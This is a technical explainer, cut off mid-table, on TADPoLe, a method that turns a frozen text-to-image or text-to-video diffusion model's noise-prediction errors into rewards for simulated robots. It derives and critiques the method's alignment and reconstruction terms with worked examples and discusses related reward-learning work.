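# Rewards for agents from the denoising errors of frozen text-to-image and text-to-video diffusion models

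## Diffusion models, rewards and the idea of joining them

A text-to-image diffusion model is a neural network that generates pictures from written descriptions by removing noise step by step. It can also score a picture it did not generate. To get a score, one adds noise to the picture, runs the network to estimate that noise with and without a description, and compares the results. *Text-Aware Diffusion for Policy Learning* (Luo, He and colleagues, 2024) uses such scores as rewards for simulated humanoids, dogs and robot arms. Given a sentence such as "a person kneeling", its method, TADPoLe, trains a humanoid to kneel without a hand-written formula for kneeling or a demonstration of it.

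### Why rewards are hard to write

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error. At each environment step t, it takes an action, the environment moves to a new state, and the agent receives a number called the reward. The agent's policy is the rule it uses to pick actions. The return is the discounted sum of the rewards over a whole run, r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where the discount factor γ is slightly below 1 and shrinks later rewards. Training changes the policy to increase the expected return. Luo and colleagues set γ to 0.99, so a reward 100 steps away counts for a little over a third as much as an immediate one.

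For simulated tasks, a programmer usually writes the reward as a function of quantities inside the simulator. This works for standing up. In the humanoid environment that Rocamonde, Montesinos and colleagues (2023) used in *Vision-Language Models are Zero-Shot Reward Models for Reinforcement Learning*, the standard reward depends on the height of the robot's centre of mass. For walking, the programmer can set a threshold on a speed sensor.

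A reward for kneeling is harder to write, because no single sensor measures kneeling. The programmer would have to choose the hip and knee angles, the position of the torso, and whether the agent kneels on one knee or two, and then train the agent to find out whether it satisfies the formula in some unintended way. The programmer would have to repeat this work for the splits and the lotus position.

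One alternative to the formula is a sparse success signal, which rewards the agent only when it completes the task. This signal is easy to write, but it gives the agent almost nothing to learn from early on, so training needs far more trials. Another alternative is to have people rate the agent's behaviour and train a reward model on the ratings, which Rocamonde and colleagues describe as often very expensive.

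### How a diffusion model learns to predict noise

Diffusion models learn from images that have been deliberately corrupted with noise. The standard method comes from *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (Ho, Jain and Abbeel, 2020), which defines a sequence of 1,000 small corruption steps. Each step scales the pixel values down slightly and adds a little Gaussian noise (independent random values from a bell curve, one for every pixel and colour channel). The variance of the added noise increases linearly from 0.0001 at the first step to 0.02 at the last.

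Nobody has to run the chain one link at a time, because the corruptions add up to a single formula for any noise level t_noise:

noisy image = √ᾱ · image + √(1 − ᾱ) · ε

Here ε is the source noise, and the schedule sets ᾱ, a number between 0 and 1 that falls as t_noise rises. Under the schedule of Ho and colleagues, the multiplier on the image is about 0.95 at noise level 100, 0.28 at level 500 and 0.006 at level 1000, where almost nothing of the image remains. Diffusion researchers often write the noise level as t, which is unrelated to the agent's environment step t.

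A network then learns to recover the source noise from the noisy image. One round of training goes as follows:

1. Take an image from the training set.
2. Draw a noise level at random between 1 and 1000, and draw the source noise ε.
3. Mix the two with the formula above.
4. Feed the noisy image and the noise level to the network, which outputs a prediction ε̂ of the source noise.
5. Adjust the network's weights to reduce the squared error ‖ε − ε̂‖².

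The derivation of this loss includes an extra weight for each noise level. Ho and colleagues dropped these weights, so training puts less emphasis on almost clean images, which are easy to denoise. On a standard set of small photographs, their FID, which measures the distance between generated and real images (lower is better), fell from 13.51 to 3.17.

*The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025), a recent textbook, likens the trained network to a "noise detective". The network receives the image and the noise combined in one array of numbers, and it can separate them only to the extent that it has learned the regularities of images in training. Subtracting the predicted noise from the noisy image and rescaling gives an estimate of the clean original, and the textbook treats predicting the noise and predicting the clean image as mathematically equivalent. To generate a new image, one starts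 from pure noise and applies the network many times, removing a little of the predicted noise each time. Scoring an existing image takes only one prediction, because one can measure that prediction's error.

### Prompts, empty prompts and guidance

A text-to-image model also takes a text description, or prompt, as input. In *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues, 2021), a text encoder turns the prompt into a series of vectors, and cross-attention layers inside the noise-predicting network combine those vectors with the image features at each location. The loss stays the same, so the network still has to predict the source noise, and the prompt helps it do so.

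TADPoLe also needs a prediction made without a prompt. In *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, Ho and Salimans (2022) trained one network to make both conditional and unconditional predictions by replacing the condition with an empty placeholder in a random share of the training examples. Given the placeholder, the trained network makes an unconditional prediction. They used category labels as conditions instead of sentences. Replacing the label in 10 or 20 per cent of examples worked about equally well, and replacing it in 50 per cent was consistently worse, so the unconditional task seems to need only a small part of the network's capacity.

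Ho and Salimans wanted both predictions in order to make better pictures. At each step of generation they computed the two and pushed the result past the conditional one, away from the unconditional one:

guided prediction = (1 + w) · conditional − w · unconditional

The guidance scale w sets the strength of the guidance. On 64-by-64 images, raising w from 0 to 4 lifted the Inception score, which is higher when a classifier can label the pictures with confidence, from about 54 to 260. Over the same range, the FID worsened from 1.8 to 26 because the pictures became more alike. Guidance requires two passes through the network at every step. *Survey of Video Diffusion Models* (2025) describes the same procedure for video generators.

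If both predictions were exact, the difference between them would be proportional to the gradient of log p(prompt | noisy image), which gives the direction in which to change the noisy image so that the prompt fits it better or worse. Ho and Salimans warn that the outputs of real networks need not be the gradient of any classifier, and that nothing guaranteed in advance that the difference would be useful. Their evidence that it is useful comes from the images they generated with it.

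### Working on compressed images

Most of the numbers in a digital image describe detail that nobody can see, and a diffusion model that works on pixels processes all of it. Rombach and colleagues cite training runs of 150 to 1,000 GPU-days for the strongest pixel-based models. In their alternative, latent diffusion, a separate encoder network compresses the image to a smaller grid of numbers, called the latent, and a decoder network turns a latent back into an image. Compression by a factor of 8 per side, for instance, reduces a 512-by-512 image to a 64-by-64 grid. The diffusion model is then trained and run only on latents.

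Stable Diffusion, the image model in TADPoLe, is of this type. *SDXL* (2023), which describes a later version, notes that its encoder and decoder stay fixed. With such a model, adding noise to a frame means encoding the frame and then adding noise to the latent, and the predicted noise has the same shape as the latent. TADPoLe never uses the decoder because it doesn't need the denoised picture.

### Frozen models as critics

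TADPoLe's immediate forerunner, *DreamFusion* (Poole, Jain and colleagues, 2022), generates 3D objects from text. It had no large collection of captioned 3D objects to train on, so it used Imagen, a text-to-image model from Google. The method starts with a random 3D scene, represented by a small neural network, and renders it from a random camera position. It adds noise to the rendered view, has Imagen predict that noise given the prompt, and subtracts the added noise from the prediction. The difference shows how the pixels should change, and the method passes this correction back through the renderer to the scene's parameters. After many repetitions from many angles, the scene looks like the prompt from all sides. The paper calls Imagen a "frozen critic", where "frozen" means that its weights never change.

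In that work, Poole and colleagues first tried changing the scene to minimise the diffusion model's own training loss. This did not produce realistic images, even when they optimised pixels directly instead of a 3D scene. They got results only after leaving out the factor of the gradient that runs back through the diffusion network. This bears on TADPoLe because it shows that a low denoising error is not enough by itself to make a picture good.

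DreamFusion replaced the critic used in Dream Fields, an earlier text-to-3D system. That critic was CLIP, a pair of encoders that map images and captions into a shared space where matching pairs lie close together. Rocamonde and colleagues applied CLIP to reinforcement learning in a method called VLM-RM. They rendered the agent after each action and used the cosine similarity between CLIP's encodings of the image and a one-sentence prompt as the reward. A simulated humanoid learned five of the eight poses they tried, including kneeling, the splits and the lotus position, with a 100 per cent success rate on each. The rate was 64 per cent for hands on hips and zero for both standing on one leg and crossing the arms. A single rater labelled the results, and Rocamonde and colleagues concede that their protocol is basic and might be biased. Only the largest public CLIP model was good enough. Realistic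 rendering also mattered. In a classic exercise where a car has to climb a hill, training failed with plain graphics and succeeded once the hill and the car had textures. *Vision-Language Models as a Source of Rewards* (2023) also uses an off-the-shelf CLIP model, to train a single agent on thousands of goals expressed in words.

Other researchers took rewards from models that generate video. Escontrela, Adeniji and colleagues (2023), in *Video Prediction Models as Rewards for Reinforcement Learning*, trained a model on videos of experts to predict each frame from the frames before it. Their method, VIPER, rewards the agent with the log-probability that the model assigns to the next frame, plus a bonus for exploration, so an agent scores high when its behaviour looks like the experts'. VIPER came close to expert performance on a suite of simulated control tasks without any task reward. For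 the control tasks and the Atari games, however, Escontrela and colleagues made the expert videos by training agents on the ground-truth reward and recording their best episodes, so the method still depended indirectly on a task reward.

*Diffusion Reward* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) replaces the frame predictor with a video diffusion model, again trained on expert videos. The model generates several possible next frames from the agent's recent ones. These frames are similar after expert-like behaviour and differ more after random behaviour, so the reward is the negative of their estimated entropy, a measure of how much they vary. Huang and colleagues add an exploration bonus and the task's sparse success signal. They report improvements of 38 and 35 per cent over the best competing methods on two sets of robot manipulation tasks, and the reward also worked on some tasks that were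 not in the videos. Like VIPER, the method needs expert videos from the same kind of environment, and neither method lets a person specify a new task in words.

### From TADPols to TADPoLe

By 2023, CLIP could turn a sentence into a reward, and generative models could supply rewards where expert footage existed. *Text-Aware Diffusion Policies*, a workshop version of TADPoLe from that year, proposed taking the reward from a text-to-image model without such footage. It treats the agent as a trainable video renderer, in which the policy chooses actions and the simulator draws the resulting frames. DreamFusion had adjusted a scene until its views matched a prompt, and a policy could be adjusted in the same way until its frames matched one. The method, then called TADPols, was tested on locomotion, partly to see whether a model trained only on still images could judge behaviour that unfolds over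 time.

The full paper by Luo, He, Zeng and Sun, all at Brown University, followed at the machine learning conference NeurIPS in 2024. It covers fixed poses and robot manipulation as well as locomotion, and adds a variant with a text-to-video model, Video-TADPoLe. They name DreamFusion as their inspiration and compare the simulator's physics, which keeps an agent's frames consistent in time, to the ray tracing that keeps DreamFusion's views consistent in space. DreamFusion has to send its corrections back through the renderer, whereas a reinforcement learning algorithm needs only a numerical reward at each step, so the simulator can remain a black box. Luo and colleagues describe TADPoLe as the first approach to use general-purpose visual generative models for policy learning with no training on the target environment.

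After each environment step, TADPoLe adds noise to the rendered frame and has a frozen diffusion model predict that noise, once with the text prompt and once with an empty prompt. It computes the reward for that step from the error of each prediction and the difference between the two predictions. An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm then trains the policy to increase this reward.

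## How one frame becomes a reward

Luo and colleagues choose the text prompt at the start of a training run and keep it for the whole run. At environment step t, TADPoLe then computes the reward as follows:

1. The agent receives the current state of the simulated body, sₜ, and takes an action, aₜ.
2. The simulator works out the next state, sₜ₊₁, and draws it as an image. This image is the rendered frame.
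3. Stable Diffusion's encoder compresses the frame into a latent.
4. The program draws a noise level t_noise at random from a range near the middle of the scale. It also draws the source noise e, with one Gaussian value for each number in the latent.
5. It mixes the latent with e, using the same formula as in diffusion training.
6. The frozen network predicts the source noise twice from this noisy latent. The conditional prediction c uses the prompt, and the unconditional prediction u uses an empty prompt.
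7. The program computes the alignment term and the reconstruction term from e, c and u. It multiplies each term by a weight, compresses it with a function called symlog, and adds the two results to get the reward rₜ.
8. It stores sₜ, aₜ, rₜ and sₜ₊₁ as one record, from which the agent later learns.

The program draws new source noise at every step, so two identical frames can receive different rewards. In Meta-World, a collection of simulated robot-arm tasks, Luo and colleagues also add a sparse success signal, multiplied by 2, before step 8.

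### What the diffusion model receives

The reward for an action comes from the frame that follows it, because the action's effect is not visible earlier. The initial state of a run therefore never receives a score.

The agent acts on the simulator's state, such as joint positions and speeds, and does not receive the picture. The diffusion model receives only the picture and the prompt, so it has no speed sensor reading even if the ground-truth reward for walking depends on one. In the basic version of the method, it also has no earlier frame to compare with, although the video version scores several frames together.

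Everything in the picture can affect the reward, including the background. Luo and colleagues changed the terrain in the humanoid and dog environments to green grass under a blue sky. Their GitHub repository, brown-palm's *Text-Aware Diffusion for Policy Learning (TADPoLe)*, includes the two background images and the modified environment files. Its instructions explain how to train a humanoid to do the splits by loading the environment for standing and changing only the prompt, from "a person standing" to "a person doing splits".

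The reward needs three parts of Stable Diffusion: the image encoder (34 million parameters), the text encoder (340 million) and the noise-predicting network (866 million). The network makes both predictions from the same noisy latent at the same noise level. Only the prompt differs, so any gap between c and u comes from the prompt.

### The two terms

The alignment term is the squared distance between the two predictions:

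alignment = ‖c − u‖²

The double bars stand for the length of a vector, so ‖c − u‖² is the sum of the squared differences between the entries of c and u. The source noise does not appear in the formula. The term is zero if the prompt does not change the prediction, and it grows as the two predictions differ more.

Luo and colleagues expect a larger gap when the frame matches the prompt. They reason that without a prompt, any clean image is acceptable, so the unconditional prediction makes only small edits that move the noisy frame towards the nearest cluster of typical images. A prompt makes the target more specific. If the noisy frame still contains features that fit the description, the conditional prediction moves it further, towards the kind of image described, which they call "extra work". If the frame is unrelated to the prompt, it has few relevant features, so the prompt has little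 effect and the gap stays small.

Luo and colleagues present this as a hypothesis about how the network behaves, and they limit it to a suitable range of noise levels.

The reconstruction term compares both predictions with the source noise:

reconstruction = ‖u − e‖² − ‖c − e‖²

The first part is the squared error of the unconditional prediction, and the second is the squared error of the conditional one. The term is positive when the prompt makes the prediction more accurate and negative when the prompt makes it less accurate.

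Luo and colleagues added this term to encourage natural behaviour, such as a humanoid walking like a pedestrian. They start from the conditional error alone. If the network predicts the source noise exactly, subtracting the prediction from the noisy frame gives back the original frame. They take this as a sign that the frame looks plausible given the model's training images. A frame with a strange pose should be harder to recover, because the network would tend to replace the pose with a more common one.

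A little algebra shows that noise error and reconstruction error are the same thing on different scales. With z for the latent of the frame and ᾱ as in the noising formula, the estimate of the clean latent that follows from c is

estimate = z + √((1 − ᾱ)/ᾱ) · (e − c)

The estimate differs from z by the noise error e − c times a factor that depends only on the noise level. The same holds for u, with error e − u. At a given noise level, the reconstruction term therefore measures how much closer the prompt brings the estimate to the actual frame, and the alignment term measures how far apart the two estimates are.

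Luo and colleagues subtract the conditional error from the unconditional error, rather than using the simpler reward of minimising the conditional error, because they also want the prompt to improve the prediction. If a frame looks so ordinary that the network recovers it perfectly with or without the prompt, both errors are zero and so is the reconstruction term. The term is also zero for a frame that the network recovers equally badly in both cases. It therefore measures how much the prompt helps, which is narrower than naturalness in general.

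### Sum or mean?

Luo and colleagues describe the alignment term in words as a mean squared error, but their formula is a squared norm, which sums the squared differences without dividing by the number of entries. A 512-by-512 frame, for example, gives a Stable Diffusion latent of 64 by 64 positions with four channels, or 16,384 entries, so the squared norm would be 16,384 times the mean squared error.

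The choice affects the size of the reward, because symlog compresses large values more than small ones. For a fixed latent size, it does not affect which of two frames has the larger alignment term, or whether the reconstruction term is positive. The instructions in the released code do not settle the question, because they cover installation and training commands but not the formula, which is in the source files.

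The published settings suggest that the alignment term is a mean rather than a sum. Luo and colleagues multiply the term by 2,000 and report that the final reward stays roughly between 0 and 1. Leaving the reconstruction term aside, the reward stays below 1 only if the alignment term is below about 0.00086. If the term is a mean, this limit corresponds to a typical difference of about 0.03 between matching entries of c and u, or 3 per cent of the standard deviation of the source noise. If it is a sum over 16,384 entries, the typical difference is about 0.0002, which seems too small given how much the prompt matters in image generation.

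### An example with two numbers

To illustrate how the terms behave, suppose a latent has two numbers, with source noise e = (1, 0) and unconditional prediction u = (0.6, 0.2). The unconditional squared error is 0.4² + 0.2² = 0.20. The example uses sums, as in the printed formulas; taking means would halve every result.

Suppose first that the prompt helps, and that the conditional prediction is c = (0.8, 0.1):

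- alignment = (0.8 − 0.6)² + (0.1 − 0.2)² = 0.04 + 0.01 = 0.05
- conditional error = (0.8 − 1)² + (0.1 − 0)² = 0.04 + 0.01 = 0.05
- reconstruction = 0.20 − 0.05 = 0.15

The prompt has moved the prediction halfway from u to the true noise, and both terms are positive.

Now suppose that the prompt pulls the prediction far in the wrong direction, to c = (0.2, 0.5):

- alignment = (0.2 − 0.6)² + (0.5 − 0.2)² = 0.16 + 0.09 = 0.25
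- conditional error = (0.2 − 1)² + (0.5 − 0)² = 0.64 + 0.25 = 0.89
- reconstruction = 0.20 − 0.89 = −0.69

The alignment term is five times as large for the second frame as for the first, although the prompt has made the prediction much worse. The reconstruction term is now negative. An agent rewarded only for alignment would therefore prefer the second frame.

Luo and colleagues took a video of a simulated dog falling over, added noise at level 500 and had Stable Diffusion denoise each frame with the prompt "a dog walking". The model recovered the frames fairly accurately when the dog was walking, but when the dog lay on the floor, it produced dogs that stood upright or walked. These images come from many rounds of denoising, whereas the reward uses a single prediction, so they illustrate the behaviour but don't give values for the two terms. They are still a problem for the "extra work"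 argument, because they show that a prompt can also strongly affect a frame that doesn't match it.

### How the terms depend on each other

The two terms share the vectors c and u, and an exact identity connects them. To derive it, write the unconditional error as the sum of two steps, one from c to u and one from e to c:

u − e = (u − c) + (c − e)

Taking the squared length of both sides gives

‖u − e‖² = ‖u − c‖² + 2⟨u − c, c − e⟩ + ‖c − e‖²

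The angle brackets denote the inner product: multiply matching entries of the two vectors and add up the results. It is positive when the vectors point in broadly the same direction, zero when they are at right angles, and negative when they point in broadly opposite directions. Subtracting ‖c − e‖² from both sides turns the left side into the reconstruction term. The first part on the right is the alignment term. Reversing the sign of both vectors in the inner product leaves its value unchanged, so

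reconstruction = alignment + 2⟨c − u, e − c⟩

The vector c − u is the change the prompt makes to the prediction, and e − c is the error that remains. If the two point the same way, the prompt has moved the prediction in a useful direction and could have moved it further. The reconstruction term is then larger than the alignment term.

In the first case, c − u and e − c are both (0.2, −0.1). Their inner product is 0.05, so the identity gives 0.05 + 2 × 0.05 = 0.15. In the second case, c − u = (−0.4, 0.3) and e − c = (0.8, −0.5). Their inner product is −0.32 − 0.15 = −0.47, so the identity gives 0.25 − 0.94 = −0.69. Both results agree with the direct calculation.

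Three more values of c, with the same e and u, fill in the picture:

| Conditional prediction c | Effect of the prompt | Alignment | 2⟨c − u, e − c⟩ | Reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.6, 0.2) | none | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (0.8, 0.1) | moves halfway to the true noise | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.15 |
| (1, 0) | reaches the true noise | 0.20 | 0 | 0.20 |
| (1.4, −0.2) | overshoots by the same distance | 0.80 | −0.80 | 0 |
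| (0.2, 0.5) | moves in the wrong direction | 0.25 | −0.94 | −0.69 |

The reconstruction term cannot exceed the unconditional error, which is 0.20 here, and it reaches that value only when the conditional prediction is perfect. The alignment term has no such limit. It is higher for the wrong direction (0.25) than for the perfect prediction (0.20), and highest for the overshoot.

An equivalent form of the identity makes the conflict between the terms easier to see:

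reconstruction = 2⟨c − u, e − u⟩ − alignment

Here e − u is the correction that the unconditional prediction needed. The alignment term now appears with a minus sign, so a larger change lowers the reconstruction term unless it points sufficiently towards the true noise. Besides measuring naturalness, the reconstruction term therefore penalises some of the frames that the alignment term favours, by an amount that depends on the weights.

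### How the agent learns from the stored reward

*Temporal Difference Learning for Model Predictive Control* (Hansen, Wang and Su, 2022) introduced TD-MPC, the learning algorithm that TADPoLe uses. Luo and colleagues chose TD-MPC because it was the first documented method to solve the simulated dog tasks with the ground-truth reward, and they kept its default settings.

An agent trained with TD-MPC plans before it acts. It tries out many sequences of actions in a learned model of the environment, takes the first action of a promising sequence, and then plans again from the new state. Running the simulator and the diffusion model for every imagined action would be very slow, so TD-MPC trains five small networks to stand in for them:

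- an encoder, which turns the simulator's state into a shorter code (100 numbers for the humanoid and the dog, and unrelated to the image latent);
- a dynamics network, which predicts the next code from the current code and an action;
- a reward predictor, which estimates the reward for that action;
- a value network, which estimates the discounted total of the present and future rewards;
- a policy network, which proposes an action.

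The networks learn from short stretches of the stored records. The diffusion reward enters this training in two places. Writing z for the code, R for the reward predictor, Q for the value network and r for the stored reward, the two losses are

(R(z, a) − r)²  and  (Q(z, a) − [r + γ · Q(z′, a′)])²

where z′ is the next code and a′ is the action that the policy network proposes there. For the value in square brackets, TD-MPC uses a slowly updated copy of Q, which keeps the target from shifting too quickly. A third loss compares the predicted next code with the code of the state that the agent actually reached. A separate loss trains the policy network to propose actions with a high estimated value.

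The diffusion model scores each frame once, when the agent reaches it. The stored records contain the score but no image, and TD-MPC can reuse them in many rounds of training. The reward predictor has to estimate the score from the state and the action alone. Its estimates vary less than the scores it learns from, because a network trained on squared error tends towards the average of its targets. Over many similar records, the estimates approach the average score across different draws of source noise.

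Planning a single action for the humanoid works as follows:

1. The planner samples 512 sequences of five actions from a Gaussian distribution. The policy network contributes about 5 per cent more.
2. For each sequence, the dynamics network predicts the codes that would follow.
3. The planner adds up the predicted rewards for the five actions, with discounting, and adds the estimated value of what comes after them.
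4. It keeps the 64 best sequences and shifts the Gaussian distribution towards them, giving the higher-scoring ones more weight.
5. After 12 rounds of this, the planner samples a sequence from the final distribution, and the agent carries out its first action.

With these settings, the planner chooses each action by comparing about 6,400 imagined sequences, using about 32,000 predicted rewards. For the dog, it runs 8 rounds instead of 12. After each action, the simulator draws one frame, and the diffusion model scores it.

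The dynamics network is inaccurate at the start of training, so Hansen and colleagues begin with a planning horizon of one action and extend it to five over the first 25,000 steps. They also prevent the Gaussian distribution from becoming too narrow during this period, so that the agent keeps trying different actions. The policy network can act without the planner but generally performs worse.

TD-MPC trains its five networks with gradients, but no gradient passes through the diffusion model or the simulator. The two noise predictions contain detailed information about how a frame differs from what the prompt describes, but the agent receives only the final reward, a single number.

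Planning with predicted rewards adds a source of error. The planner may choose an action sequence because the reward predictor overestimates its reward. After the agent takes the first action, the diffusion model scores the resulting frame, and the new record can correct the estimate. This process doesn't correct errors in the diffusion reward itself. If a frame earns a high reward because the prompt pushed the prediction in the wrong direction, the reward predictor learns that high reward, and the planner searches for actions that lead to similar frames.

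## What the two terms measure

Luo and colleagues expect the gap between the predictions c and u to widen when the frame matches the prompt better. One way to check this is to work out what the gap would measure for an ideal denoiser, one with the lowest possible average squared error on the training images and captions. Diffusion training moves a network towards this ideal, although no real network reaches it.

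### The slope of an implicit classifier

An ideal denoiser's prediction is tied to the probability density of noisy frames, p(noisy frame). The gradient of a quantity, written ∇, is a vector that points in the direction in which the quantity rises fastest, and its length gives the steepness. With σ = √(1 − ᾱ), the multiplier on the noise, the two predictions are

u = −σ ∇ log p(noisy frame)

c = −σ ∇ log p(noisy frame | prompt)

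The minus signs appear because noise pushes a frame away from likely images, while the gradient points back towards them. Bayes' rule links the two densities:

log p(noisy frame | prompt) = log p(prompt | noisy frame) + log p(noisy frame) − log p(prompt)

The last part does not depend on the frame, so it disappears when one takes the gradient with respect to the noisy frame. Subtracting u from c then leaves

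c − u = −σ ∇ log p(prompt | noisy frame)

and therefore

alignment = σ² ‖∇ log p(prompt | noisy frame)‖²

The classifier p(prompt | noisy frame) gives the probability that a noisy frame belongs with the prompt. It is implicit in the two predictions and was not trained separately. Its value is high when the frame matches the prompt well. However, the alignment term is the squared slope of the classifier's logarithm, and that slope can be zero where the probability peaks. If the match is already certain, a small change to the frame does not alter the probability, so the alignment term is zero.

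*Classifier-Free Guidance* (2025), a theoretical analysis of image generation for data with many dimensions, reaches the same conclusion. Once the noise is low enough, a noisy sample almost surely belongs to a single class, and the conditional prediction for that class matches the unconditional one. A prompt for a different class can still produce a large gap between the two predictions. *The Entropic Signature of Class Speciation in Diffusion Models* (2026) uses an entropy measure to locate the noise levels at which class features emerge, and cites experiments in which guidance had little effect at low and high noise. Luo and colleagues concede in an appendix that, if the noise is too low, their reward may fall as the match improves.

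### A world with two pictures

The ranking can go badly wrong. For example, suppose that a latent is a single number and that there are only two pictures, equally common. One has the value +1 and the caption "kneeling", and the other has the value −1 and the caption "standing". ᾱ is 0.5, so the picture and the noise are both multiplied by 0.71.

With the prompt "kneeling", the clean value must be +1, so c is the noise that leads from +1 to the noisy value. If the picture was −1 instead, the noise must have been larger by 2. Without a prompt, the ideal prediction is the average of these two possibilities, weighted by their probabilities. If P is the probability that the noisy value came from the kneeling picture, then

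u = P · c + (1 − P) · (c + 2) = c + 2(1 − P)

The alignment term is therefore 4(1 − P)². It falls from 4 to 0 as the evidence for a match rises from none to certainty. Averaging over many draws of source noise gives these scores for the prompt "kneeling":

| Frame | Alignment | Reconstruction |
|---|---|---|
| Kneeling (+1) | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| Standing (−1) | 2.65 | −3.55 |

The alignment term is almost six times as large for the wrong picture as for the right one. The reconstruction term ranks the two pictures correctly and is negative for the wrong one.

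Real captions contain errors. If a few pictures of standing figures were captioned "kneeling", the implicit classifier's output would never quite reach zero, and its logarithm would flatten out for clear mismatches. The slope would then be small for both clear matches and clear mismatches, and steepest in between. This is closer to Luo and colleagues' expectation that the prompt has little effect on the prediction for an unrelated frame. But the alignment term would still be highest for a frame whose match to the prompt is uncertain.

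### Pointwise and mutual information

The reconstruction term has a firmer basis as a measure of match. To see why, one needs a measure of how much a caption and an image have to do with each other. Pointwise information compares how likely an image is with and without its caption:

pointwise information = log p(image | caption) − log p(image)

By Bayes' rule, the pointwise information also equals log p(caption | image) − log p(caption). Suppose one training image in 1,000 has the caption "a person kneeling". If a frame raises the probability of that caption to one half, the pointwise information is ln(0.5/0.001), or about 6.2. If the frame lowers it to one in 10,000, the result is about −2.3. Mutual information is the average of this quantity over images paired with their actual captions. The average is never negative, although single values can be.

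Kong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretable Diffusion via Information Decomposition*, showed how to calculate both quantities from denoising errors. For an ideal denoiser, the logarithm of an image's probability equals a constant minus half its squared noise error, averaged over the source noise and added up over all noise levels. The same holds with a caption. Subtracting one from the other removes the constant and gives the standard form of pointwise information:

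standard form = ½ ∫ E[‖u − e‖² − ‖c − e‖²] dα

The E stands for the average over draws of the source noise e, and α = ln(ᾱ/(1 − ᾱ)) is the logarithm of the signal-to-noise ratio, which runs from almost pure noise to an almost clean image. The expression in square brackets is TADPoLe's reconstruction term. Kong and colleagues also give a second form:

squared-gap form = ½ ∫ E[‖c − u‖²] dα

Here the expression in brackets is the alignment term. Both forms give the same mutual information when averaged over true pairs, but they can differ for a single pair. Only the standard form is a log-likelihood ratio, the logarithm of how many times more likely the image becomes given the caption. The squared-gap form cannot be negative, so it cannot show that a caption makes an image less likely.

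In the world with two pictures, both forms give ln 2, or about 0.69, for the kneeling picture with its own caption. For the standing picture with the caption "kneeling", the standard form gives minus infinity, because that pair never occurs, while the squared-gap form gives plus infinity.

*DiffusionPID* (Zawar, Dewan and colleagues, 2024), which presents a method for tracing how words shape a generated image, equates the squared-gap form with the log-likelihood ratio of a single pair. The two cannot be equal in general, because the squared gap is never negative and the ratio sometimes is.

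TADPoLe draws one noise level per frame, so each reward samples the integrand only at that level. The derivation by Kong and colleagues shows that half the reconstruction term at that level, averaged over the source noise, is the rate at which the log-likelihood ratio of the noisy frame grows as α increases. A frame's integrand can be positive at one noise level while its integral is negative, or the reverse.

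### Why the averages agree

The identity from the previous section explains both the agreement and its limits:

reconstruction = alignment + 2⟨c − u, e − c⟩

If the cross term on the right averages to zero, the two terms have the same average. For an ideal denoiser and true pairs it must do so, which Kong and colleagues derive from the orthogonality principle. The argument runs by contradiction:

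1. Suppose that the average of ⟨c − u, e − c⟩ is some positive number k.
2. Replace the prediction c with c + λ(c − u), where λ is a small positive number.
3. The average squared error changes by −2λk + λ² · E‖c − u‖². For a small enough λ, the first part outweighs the second, so the error falls.
4. But c already had the lowest possible average error, so k cannot be positive. A negative k fails in the same way with a negative λ.

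The replacement in step 2 is the guidance formula of Ho and Salimans, with λ as the guidance scale. Guidance therefore cannot make an ideal denoiser more accurate on real images, even though it makes generated images match their prompts better.

For each prompt, the cross term averages to zero at every noise level if the images are a representative sample of those with that caption. An agent's frames are not such a sample, because they come from a simulator and most of the early ones show a collapsed body. The policy also changes to increase the reward, so training can lead it toward frames on which the two terms differ. For the standing picture in the example, the cross term averages −6.20. Adding this to the alignment term of 2.65 gives a reconstruction term of −3.55.

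Kong and colleagues note that the two squared errors enter the standard form with opposite signs, so a real network's imperfections can make the estimate too high or too low, and it is neither an upper nor a lower bound.

### Which term measures naturalness?

Luo and colleagues assign text match to the alignment term and naturalness to the reconstruction term, but the likelihood ratio suggests a different assignment. The conditional error alone would measure naturalness, because over all noise levels it gives the probability of the frame given the prompt, and an odd-looking frame has a low probability. Subtracting it from the unconditional error divides that probability by the frame's probability without a prompt. If a strange pose or crude rendering makes a frame a million times less likely both with and without the prompt, the ratio stays the same.

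The remainder is log p(prompt | frame) minus a constant, since the prompt is fixed for the whole training run. In the ideal case, the integrated reconstruction term therefore measures the value of the implicit classifier on clean frames, while the alignment term measures its slope on noisy ones. The reconstruction term measures text match more directly. Neither term rewards natural appearance itself, but natural-looking behaviour could still follow indirectly, because photographs captioned "a person walking" mostly show people walking in an ordinary way.

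### Getting a reward back from the slope

If the difference between two diffusion predictions is the gradient of some function, that function can be recovered by adding up the gradient along a path. In *Extracting Reward Functions from Diffusion Models*, Nuti, Franzmeyer and Henriques (2023) learn such a function from a base model that generates ordinary trajectories and an expert model that generates trajectories that do well under some unknown reward. They train a third network to output a single number, used as the reward, whose gradient matches the difference between the two models' outputs.

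For exact models, there is a reward whose gradient equals the difference between the models, and it is unique up to an added constant. The difference between real models may not be a gradient, so the method finds the closest gradient.

Nuti and colleagues tested the idea on a ball moving through four simulated mazes, with eight goal positions in each. In 78 per cent of cases, the learned reward peaked at the goal the expert model had learned to reach. In three simulated locomotion tasks, steering a weak base model with the learned reward raised its mean score from 27.75 to 32.36, whereas steering it with a classifier trained to distinguish base from expert trajectories raised the score only to 27.84. They also compared Stable Diffusion with a version modified to avoid harmful images. The resulting reward separated the two sets of images with over 90 per cent accuracy and typically gave its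 lowest scores to unsafe or disturbing pictures.

TADPoLe starts from the same kind of difference but squares it and sums the entries, which discards its direction. This matters in the maze, where the learned reward peaks at the goal and its gradient there is therefore zero. An agent rewarded with the squared gradient would receive nothing at the goal and more around it, where the learned reward is still changing.

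The definition used by Nuti and colleagues applies to any pair of diffusion models, so it would also apply to one model with and without a prompt. Using it this way would require training a new reward network for every prompt before the agent starts, whereas TADPoLe needs no such training.

### Tests on captions and images

Despite these problems, the squared gap has done well in practice. Kong and colleagues tested it with Stable Diffusion 2.1, the version that TADPoLe uses, on a benchmark called ARO. The task is to pick the true caption of a photograph from a set in which the other captions have the same parts in a different order. The squared-gap score averages over 100 noise levels. The table gives accuracy in per cent, with OpenCLIP as a CLIP model that shares Stable Diffusion's text encoder:

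| Test | Chance | OpenCLIP | Conditional error | Squared gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attributes | 50.0 | 64.6 | 62.9 | 72.0 |
| Relations | 50.0 | 51.4 | 50.0 | 69.1 |
| Word order, COCO | 20.0 | 32.8 | 23.5 | 40.1 |
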